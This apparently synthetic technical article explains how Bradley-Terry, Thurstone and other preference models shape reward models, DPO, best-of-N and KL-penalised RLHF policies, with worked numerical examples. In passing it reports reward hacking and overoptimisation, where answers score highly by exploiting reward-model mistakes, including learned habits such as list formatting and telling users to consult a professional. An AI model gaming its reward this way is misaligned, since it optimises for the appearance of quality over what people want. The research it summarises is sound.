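# How the choice of pairwise preference model affects language models trained with RLHF

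## What does a preference model do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful tone or a clear format. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score higher.

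The human data usually take the form of comparisons: an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. People find this easier than grading. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. But reinforcement learning requires a numerical score, which a choice of A over B doesn't provide. A preference model is a rule for the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another, and in its usual form that probability depends on the two answers' scores. Once a developer has assumed such a rule, they can estimate the scores from the recorded choices. Nearly all RLHF uses the rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

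### One comparison, from label to reward

For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Annotators chose between two candidate summaries of each post. The reward model started as a copy of the language model, with an added linear layer so that it output a single number for a post and its summary.

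Suppose that the reward model currently gives the first summary $r_1 = 1.2$ and the second $r_2 = 0.4$. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each item a positive strength $p_i$ and puts the chance that the first item wins at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives the form familiar from RLHF:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

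Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The difference between the scores is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator picks the first summary.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ marks the winner and $l$ the loser. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator picked the first summary and 1.17 if they picked the second. The correction to each score is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't occur. Choosing the first summary therefore pushes the scores apart with a weight of 0.31, and choosing the second pulls them together with a weight of 0.69. If the annotator picked the first, a step of size one would move the scores to 1.51 and 0.09 and raise the predicted probability of that choice to 81%.

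If a hundred annotators judged this pair and 69 chose the first summary, the training updates from their choices would balance when the two scores differed by 0.8, the natural logarithm of 69/31. The preference model in effect converts how often annotators choose one summary over another into a difference between their scores.

Real data rarely contain such frequencies. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which uses the same formula to rank language models from people's votes. The arena data covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model. In a typical RLHF dataset, annotators compare each answer only once. That gives N/2 comparisons for N answers, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Developers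 therefore have the network predict scores from the text, so that a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers. They must then rely on the assumed curve in place of the missing frequencies.

### Why a logistic curve?

The usual justification for a preference model treats an annotator's choice as a noisy measurement of quality. In the version Sun and colleagues set out, each answer has a fixed utility $r$. An annotator perceives that utility plus an error $\varepsilon$ and picks whichever answer seems better. The first answer wins when $r_1+\varepsilon_1 > r_2+\varepsilon_2$, which is the same as $\varepsilon_2 < \varepsilon_1 + d$, where $d = r_1 - r_2$. The probability that it wins therefore depends on $d$ and on the distribution of the errors.

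Let them be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many measurements. The chance that a Gumbel error falls below ε is $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. Averaging over the possible values of the first error, and substituting $t=e^{-\varepsilon}$, gives

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-e^{-(\varepsilon+d)}}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\,e^{-e^{-\varepsilon}}\,d\varepsilon=\int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-d})}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

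The difference between two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, and the result is exactly Bradley-Terry.

Gaussian errors lead to the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The difference between two normal variables is itself normal, so the probability becomes $\Phi(d)$, where Φ is the normal distribution function and $d$ is in units of the standard deviation of that difference. Statisticians call this the probit model. The link function is the curve that turns a score difference into a probability, σ in one model and Φ in the other. Zhang and Ying (2024) explain in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* that the shared utilities determine which answer the population prefers, and the noise distribution determines by how much.

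The two curves are close in the middle, and Zhang and Ying rate both as often the most accurate models when utilities lie near each other. They part towards the extremes. Inverting each link function gives the score difference that it assigns to the same observed share of choices:

| Share choosing the first answer | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
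| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 2.0 |

The ratio grows as preferences become more lopsided, so Bradley-Terry stretches lopsided preferences further than Thurstone's model does. A constant ratio would only reflect a choice of units. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve is favored because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient, citing works on chess ratings.

The scale of the noise is also a convention. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) writes the probability as $\sigma((u_1-u_2)/\tau)$, where τ is the scale of the annotator's error, and then sets τ to 1 for simplicity. Comparisons alone cannot separate τ from the utilities, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. A reward of 1 therefore means one unit of annotator noise, and the amount of quality it represents depends on how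 large that noise is.

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both assume that each answer has one score, regardless of which answer it is compared with, and that choice probabilities depend only on the difference between scores. Because each answer has one score, the preferences must follow a consistent order. If most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C (a general preference model drops this requirement). Because only differences matter, the overall level of the scores is arbitrary, and adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability. The two assumptions also let the models predict how annotators will split on pairs that nobody has compared. If 90% of annotators choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, Bradley-Terry predicts that 98.8% will choose A over C, and Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%.

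### From reward to policy

The fitted reward now takes the annotator's place. The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, $\pi(y\mid x)$. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the high scores. Without a brake, this would carry the policy to texts unlike any that annotators had judged, where the scores mean little. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

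$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy produces, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer divided by the original model's. The coefficient β controls how heavily this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in training. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because they asked annotators to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

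This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi_r$ into the objective, which then reads $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The policy has no influence on the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$.

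If the starting model produced the two earlier summaries equally often, the optimal policy with β at 1 favours the first by $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2 to 1, which matches the odds of the annotators' choices. With β at 0.1, the odds become $e^{8}$, roughly 3,000 to 1. These odds depend exponentially on the difference in scores, so a change of link function can change the policy by altering that difference. Changing the units of the reward can also change the policy, because dividing every reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their rewards to a variance of 1, which also fixed what a given β meant.

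$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the solution expensive to use directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. Their method, DPO, solves the equation above for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

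$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Both answers share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the second line. A developer can minimise the final loss on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. The cancellation needs only the assumption about score differences. The logistic curve enters in the third line, and another link function could replace it. The preference model is still implicit in DPO. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that DPO and the two-stage method both rely on Bradley-Terry and have the same optimum over the whole population of comparisons.

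### How experiments score the result

A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the scores affects the selection. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the KL divergence of the selected answers' distribution from the starting model's as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000.

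The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, so an answer can get a high reward without being good. Checking answers with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised answers against the smaller models, the gold model's scores for those answers rose at first and later fell.

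Using this design to compare preference models requires a rule for turning gold scores into labels, and that rule is itself a preference model. Gao and colleagues always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, because they found that randomly sampled labels gave noisier results. The probability of preferring an answer was therefore a step function of the difference in gold scores, instead of the smooth curve in Bradley-Terry, and they rescaled the fitted rewards afterwards to correct the calibration. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

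The other common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained without RLHF. Incidental features such as length can inflate win rates. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their win rate by about five points. The judge can also be a language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses win rates judged by GPT-4 as a substitute for gold reward in its study of DPO and similar methods.

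### How Bradley-Terry became the default

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to two independent 2011 papers on reinforcement learning from preferences, but later researchers often cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as its starting point. In the 2017 study, people compared one- or two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the total reward over each clip. They likened the reward to an Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

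"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modified the plain Bradley-Terry formula by counting a tie as half a vote for each clip. It also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answered at random, on the grounds that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the language model GPT-2, with annotators choosing the best of four texts and a loss that extends Bradley-Terry to several options. Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs and used the plain logistic loss, without the allowance for random answers. That version spread, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for reward modelling on pairwise data. Lambert treats it as the canonical objective and a useful approximation that often works well. The papers in this line of work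 adopted the formula without testing it against alternatives, and Sun and colleagues note that the early ones did not state what it assumes about annotators.

The rivals include:

- other link functions, among them the probit, linear, Cauchy and complementary log-log;
- models with a fixed error rate, with ties, as in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), or with ordinal rewards, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026);
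- objectives that use preference probabilities directly, such as identity preference optimisation (IPO);
- general preference models, with Nash methods for training a policy on them;
- models with separate rewards for different annotators.

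## When does a different preference model lead to a different policy?

Replacing Bradley-Terry with another preference model changes the rewards that a developer gets from the same comparisons. The language model's answers may also change, depending on whether the optimisation method uses the property of the rewards that changed.

Whether the policy changes depends on three properties of the rewards. Their order is how they rank the answers to a prompt. Their spacing is the size of each gap between rewards relative to the other gaps. Their scale is the overall size of the gaps, which a developer can change by multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

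Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and 90% prefer B to C. Bradley-Terry converts these shares into a reward gap of 1.10 between A and B and 2.20 between B and C. Thurstone's model gives gaps of 0.67 and 1.28. Both models rank the answers in the same order, but their scales differ widely, with A and C 3.30 apart under Bradley-Terry and 1.96 apart under Thurstone's model. The relative spacing differs only a little, since the gap between B and C is 2.00 times the gap between A and B under Bradley-Terry and 1.90 times under Thurstone's model.

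All link functions that increase steadily and equal 50% at a score difference of zero rank the answers in the same order, because they assign the higher score to whichever answer the majority chose. Two such functions can produce different orders only when no set of scores reproduces all the observed preference shares, so each fit is approximate. This can happen when a developer pools annotators with different tastes.

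### Best-of-N uses only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to get only the order right. They call this property order consistency. For any two answers, the fitted reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r$ must agree about which is better:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

A fitted reward that meets this condition is an increasing transformation of the true one, $\hat r = h(r)$. The transformation may distort every predicted preference probability, but the answer with the highest true reward still has the highest fitted reward, so best-of-N selects the same answer. Suppose a starting model produces A, B and C equally often, and A has the highest true reward, followed by B and then C. The best of three samples is A if at least one of them is A, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. The probability is 26% for B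 and 4% for C, and all three figures are the same whichever link function produced the scores.

Sun and colleagues compare this to ordinary classification, where developers often care more about whether a classifier picks the right label than whether its confidence is accurate. Bradley-Terry reward models are trained to do both, which may be harder. Sun and colleagues instead train a standard classifier on single answers, labelled by whether each won or lost its comparison, and use its output as the reward, which requires no particular link function. Their theory assumes only that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the true difference between answers is larger. Both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models meet that assumption.

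They also bound the errors that noisy labels can cause in such a model's ordering. If its ordering matches the labels on all but a fraction δε of pairs, it matches the true ordering on at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of them, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators fall below a required accuracy. For ε = 0.01, the required accuracy is 99.5%. Ordinary annotators are much less consistent. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), two people judged the same 200 pairs and agreed on 78%. The bound therefore guarantees little for typical preference data. With enough labels, a model could still recover the true order as long as annotators are right more often than not on every pair, because most labels for each pair would then favour the better answer.

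### A KL penalty also uses the spacing

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies a different optimiser: the policy with the highest average reward among all those within a fixed divergence of the starting model. For the KL divergence, the solution has the exponential form given earlier, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that a reward $r$ with coefficient β and another reward $r'$ with coefficient β′ lead to the same policy. Solving each formula for its reward and eliminating the policy gives

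$$r'(x,y)=\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,r(x,y)+b(x).$$

The term $b(x)$ combines the two normalising constants and depends only on the prompt. Two rewards can therefore produce the same policy only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, shared by all prompts, plus a shift that may vary by prompt. Applying any other increasing function to the rewards changes the policy.

According to Kallus, scaling up the rewards moves the policy further from the starting model if β is fixed. If the divergence is fixed instead, the developer adjusts β to meet the limit, which cancels the scaling. Kallus also proves that small errors in spacing have small effects. The error in the policy is at most a constant times the error in the reward that remains after the best possible rescaling and shifts.

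Sun and colleagues write that an increasing transformation will not affect the results of optimisation, and they name sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits (in which a system repeatedly picks one option and observes its reward) as the settings. Their claim holds for best-of-N but not for training with a KL penalty. It does not conflict with Kallus's result because the two results apply to different optimisers.

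The three answers show how much the spacing affects the optimal policy. The table gives this policy for a starting model that produces each answer equally often.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, Bradley-Terry rewards, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| KL penalty, Thurstone rewards, β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| KL penalty, Thurstone rewards rescaled to the same A–C gap | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
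| Best of three samples, either model | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

At the same β, switching from Bradley-Terry to Thurstone's model moves 12.4 percentage points of probability away from A. Multiplying the Thurstone rewards by 1.68, so that A and C are again 3.30 apart, cuts the difference between the policies to 0.7 points, so about 94% of the original difference came from the scale of the rewards. Lowering β from 1 to 0.59 has the same effect as the multiplication. Comparing link functions at a single β therefore mostly compares two strengths of KL penalty. A fair comparison has to tune β separately for each link function or match the policies' KL divergence from the reference policy.

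A developer can also keep the KL penalty but remove the spacing between rewards by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that increasing transformations of the reward leave these quantiles unchanged. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the resulting optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its quantile. The three answers' quantiles are then one third apart, and at β = 1 both link functions give probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The drawback is that a 75% preference and a 90% preference now count the same.

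Quantiles suit a developer who cares about win rates. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that a policy's win rate against the starting model, measured by the reward, depends on the reward only through these quantiles. But quantiles discard the spacing between rewards and keep their order, so they do not protect against a reward model that gets the order wrong. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N is optimal for win rate when the developer tunes N, but that it remains open to reward hacking, in which answers score highly by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

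### Can comparisons reveal the spacing?

If spacing affects the policy, it would help to learn it from the data instead of from an assumed curve, which is possible in principle. Suppose we add a fourth answer, D, and find that 75% of annotators prefer B to D and 75% prefer D to C. Any link function assigns equal gaps to equal shares, so the gaps between A and B, B and D, and D and C are all the same size. The gap from B to C is therefore exactly twice the gap from A to B under any link function.

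Kallus proves more generally that comparisons covering a rich enough range of answers determine the rewards up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt, neither of which affects a policy with a fixed divergence. The proof uses the fact that reward differences must add up along a chain of answers, and the only increasing functions that preserve such sums multiply by a constant. Kallus then builds training methods that leave the link function unspecified, and tests them on synthetic data and a Qwen3 model.

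The two models are hard to tell apart in practice. With D included, Bradley-Terry predicts that 90% of annotators will choose B over C, and Thurstone's model predicts 91.1%. Distinguishing these predictions by two standard errors would take close to 3,000 judgements of that one pair, even if the other shares were known exactly. RLHF datasets rarely repeat a pair, so any evidence about the spacing has to come from many different pairs.

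### Spacing affects how fast training works

The exponential formula describes training that has reached its optimum. Developers usually stop earlier, after a few passes through the prompts, and the spacing also affects how far the policy has moved by that point.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse policy gradient methods, which sample answers and raise the probability of those that score better than the others. If the answers that the policy is likely to produce all receive nearly the same reward, these methods have very little signal for improving the policy. They measure how much the rewards differ by their variance across the policy's own answers. They prove that, as this variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an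 eighth therefore doubles this lower bound on the time.

Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. One of the rewards was the ground truth, altered to keep the same ranking of all answers but give them closer scores. They first put all the rewards on a common scale, so the alteration changed only the spacing of the scores. The altered reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the ground truth and between 0.31 and 0.63 for five reward models trained on comparisons. Those five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Despite its perfect ranking, the altered reward raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For best-of-N, however, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

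Policies trained on the less accurate rewards made early progress, but with enough training they levelled off sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell. The experiment also used a deliberately extreme distortion of the spacing, whereas Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model disagree about the relative size of the gaps by only 5% in the three-answer example. Razin and colleagues' result therefore shows that spacing can slow training, but not that changing the link function would slow it noticeably.

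### Spacing sets the trade-offs between prompts

Developers use one β for all prompts, so it cannot correct differences between preference models in the relative sizes of reward gaps across prompts. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer the better of two answers to a medical question, and 75% prefer the better of two poems. Bradley-Terry gives reward gaps of 4.60 and 1.10, a ratio of 4.2, while Thurstone's model gives 2.33 and 0.67, a ratio of 3.4. If developers choose β for each preference model so that the two policies agree on the poems, the policies disagree on the medical question. With β at 1 for Bradley-Terry and a starting model that gives both answers to each prompt equal probability, the Bradley-Terry policy gives the worse medical answer 1.0% of the time and the Thurstone policy 2.2% of the time.

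The ratio also matters because all prompts share the network's weights, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Under Bradley-Terry, the average reward rises as long as the policy loses fewer than 4.2 percentage points on the poem for every point it gains on the medical question. Under Thurstone's model, the limit is 3.4 points. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) found such conflicts when they followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began, although the overall loss fell.

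Whitfill and Slocum doubt that any link function can set these rates correctly. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Because the two improvements produce the same share of choices, any link function, including Bradley-Terry's, assigns them the same reward gap. Choice frequencies measure how reliably annotators notice a difference, which may have little to do with how much it matters.

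An impossibility theorem shows that binary labels, which record only which answer is better, cannot always identify the policy a developer would prefer. Suppose one policy is better on a first prompt and another is better on a second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt is more important. They would supply identical labels, so a training algorithm that sees only those labels must choose the same policy for both developers and must be wrong for one. The theorem does not cover repeated noisy choices, which also show how often each answer is chosen, but the spelling example is an objection to treating that frequency as a measure of importance.

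They propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five annotators, who reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A modified DPO loss then fits the reward differences to the stated amounts. In one experiment, annotators could state directly which of two simple models they preferred overall. The modified loss chose a model they liked at least as well as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for standard DPO.

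In a second experiment, with labels from a gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, the modified loss reached a 50% higher average gold reward than DPO. DPO received only the noise-free sign of each difference in gold reward, so the result measures the value of data on how far apart two answers are in reward. It doesn't show whether another link function would have done better. On the human data, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. The modified method did better when Whitfill and Slocum weighted examples by the stated amounts, 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on purely stylistic differences, 55.6% to 66.7%.

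Whitfill and Slocum also cite the distribution of the amounts as evidence against Bradley-Terry, because it is more peaked than a logistic distribution and has thinner tails. This evidence is weaker because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic errors when annotators compare a given pair, while the distribution over a whole dataset also depends on which pairs it contains.

### Changing the spacing on purpose

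A developer who distrusts the spacing of a fitted reward can reshape it before optimisation. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one such transformation from a definition of the goal. They call an answer good if annotators would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and they want the policy to produce the starting model's answers in proportion to their probability of being good. Matching this target to the exponential formula requires the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Under Bradley-Terry, it is

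$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of the reference answer. The curve is nearly a straight line well below the reference and flattens above it. Consider two answers that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, optimising the raw reward makes the second about ten times as likely relative to the first as it was in the starting model. After the transformation the factor is 1.01. Wang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

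The transformation partly removes the effect of the choice of link function. With B as the reference and β at 1, each answer's weight in the policy is its win rate against B: 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B itself and 0.1 for C. The policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.56, 0.37 and 0.07. If the developer had fitted Thurstone's model and used Φ in place of σ, the weights would be identical, because both models reproduce the same observed win rates. The choice of link function would then matter only for answers that nobody had compared with the reference.

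Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training a small PaLM 2 model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. The reference reward for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt, and for harmlessness it was the reward of a stock refusal. They varied the KL coefficient and compared policies at similar distances from the starting model, to separate the effect of the rewards' spacing from that of their scale. The transformed rewards gave higher win rates at every distance, according to both a prompted PaLM 2 judge and a larger reward model. The resulting policies were also less prone to format answers as lists and tell users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored highly.

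Their ablations fit Kallus's theorem. Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid shifts all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount, and it did not change performance. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference reward made results worse. Bradley-Terry leaves the level of the rewards on each prompt arbitrary, so without a reference the log-sigmoid can flatten at a different answer quality for each prompt.

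Transforming rewards can affect even best-of-N if the developer adds several rewards together. Wang and colleagues describe one answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two answers have equal sums of Bradley-Terry rewards. The balanced answer scores higher under Thurstone's model, by 2.56 to 2.20, and ranks higher by a factor of 1.8 under the log-sigmoid transformation. Changing the spacing of the separate rewards can therefore change how answers rank on the sum. In best-of-N experiments with up to 191 samples, adding transformed rewards improved both qualities together more often than a weighted sum of raw rewards did.

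Fu and colleagues use the win probability itself, $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, as the reward. This reward rises fastest when $r$ is near $r_{\text{ref}}$ and cannot exceed 1. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on the UltraFeedback dataset and measured length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with a language model as the judge.

| Reward used in PPO | Effect on the rewards | Win rate |
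|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | Shift and scale | 0.03% |
| Rescaled to the running minimum and maximum | Shift and scale | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, after Wang and colleagues | Spacing | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid, Fu and colleagues | Spacing and bounds | 70.8% |

Most of the improvement from 0.1% to 70.8% was available without changing the relative spacing of the rewards. Rescaling to the running minimum and maximum is linear at any given moment, so it preserves that spacing, and it reached 67.0%. Squeezing all rewards into the range from 0 to 1 works much like raising the KL coefficient, and Fu and colleagues found separately that raising that coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Much of the raw reward's failure therefore seems to come from a penalty too weak for the size of the rewards. The log-sigmoid's poor result is also hard to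 weigh against Wang and colleagues' findings, because Fu and colleagues did not match the policies' distance from the starting model in this comparison.

The benefit also varied with the model and the algorithm. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO with raw rewards eventually collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and the sigmoid reward prevented this. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to predict future reward. GRPO has no critic, and the effect was smaller under it. Fu and colleagues say this supports their view that bounded rewards help mainly by making the critic's task easier. They also report that the sigmoid did little to improve a run's best checkpoint and mainly kept the policy good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training before it deteriorated.

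## What happens when the assumed link function is wrong?

To measure the harm from a wrong link function, an experimenter has to know the right one. The cleanest tests therefore use simulated annotators. Kallus fixes a reward and generates every label from it with the formula

$$P(y_1\succ y_0)=\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big),$$

where $u$ is the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of $y_0$. At $s=0$ the formula is logistic and Bradley-Terry is correct (the factor 4 only sets the scale of the noise). A larger $s$ flattens the middle of the curve. By $s=1.5$, annotators choose almost at random between answers whose rewards differ by less than about 1, and almost unanimously once the difference passes 2.5. The curve still rises everywhere and equals 50% at a difference of zero, so a majority always favours the better answer. Only the relation between the size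 of the majority and the size of the difference is wrong.

### DPO on simulated labels

In the larger of his two tests, Kallus used a small neural network in place of a language model. Each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers and each answer was one of 10 actions, which the starting policy chose with equal probability. A second network of the same design supplied the true reward. Each method trained on 1,000 labelled pairs, and Kallus repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each of several values of $s$ between 0 and 1.5. He compared the methods' average true reward at a KL divergence of 0.2 from the starting policy, so that the scale of a method's rewards would not affect the comparison.

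DPO performed well at $s=0$ and got worse as $s$ grew. A calculation with two prompts shows how this can happen even with unlimited data. Suppose each prompt has two answers, which differ in reward by 1 on the first prompt and by 2 on the second. At $s=1.5$, 56% of annotators choose the better answer on the first prompt and 94% on the second. Bradley-Terry converts these shares into reward differences of 0.24 and 2.76, a ratio of 11.5 instead of 2. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and the average KL divergence from it is limited to 0.2, the best policy gives the better answer 72% of the time on the first prompt and 87% on the second. The policy based on Bradley-Terry rewards does so 55% and 91% of the time. It uses almost all of the permitted divergence on the second prompt, and it improves average reward over the starting model by about 8% less than the best policy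 does.

### Training without a known link function

Kallus compares DPO with three methods that leave the link function open. Like DPO, they work with the reward implied by a policy. For a pair of answers, let

$$t=\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}.$$

For the optimal policy, $t$ is the true reward difference divided by β. The probability that an annotator chooses $y_1$ is some increasing function Ψ of $t$. DPO assumes that Ψ is logistic. The alternatives treat Ψ as unknown and look for a policy whose values of $t$ predict the labels well. When Ψ is unknown, multiplying $t$ by a positive constant can be offset by a change in Ψ that leaves the predictions the same, so the labels no longer determine how far the policy should move from the starting model. The developer sets that distance after training by multiplying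 $t$ by whatever constant meets the KL budget.

Profiled semiparametric preference optimisation (PSPO) fits the link function alongside the policy. It computes $t$ for every pair under the current policy, sorts the pairs by $t$, and finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the labels most probable. If four sorted pairs have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, the middle two labels are out of order, so PSPO averages them and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. PSPO then holds this curve fixed while it updates the policy for several gradient steps, before sorting the pairs again and refitting the curve.

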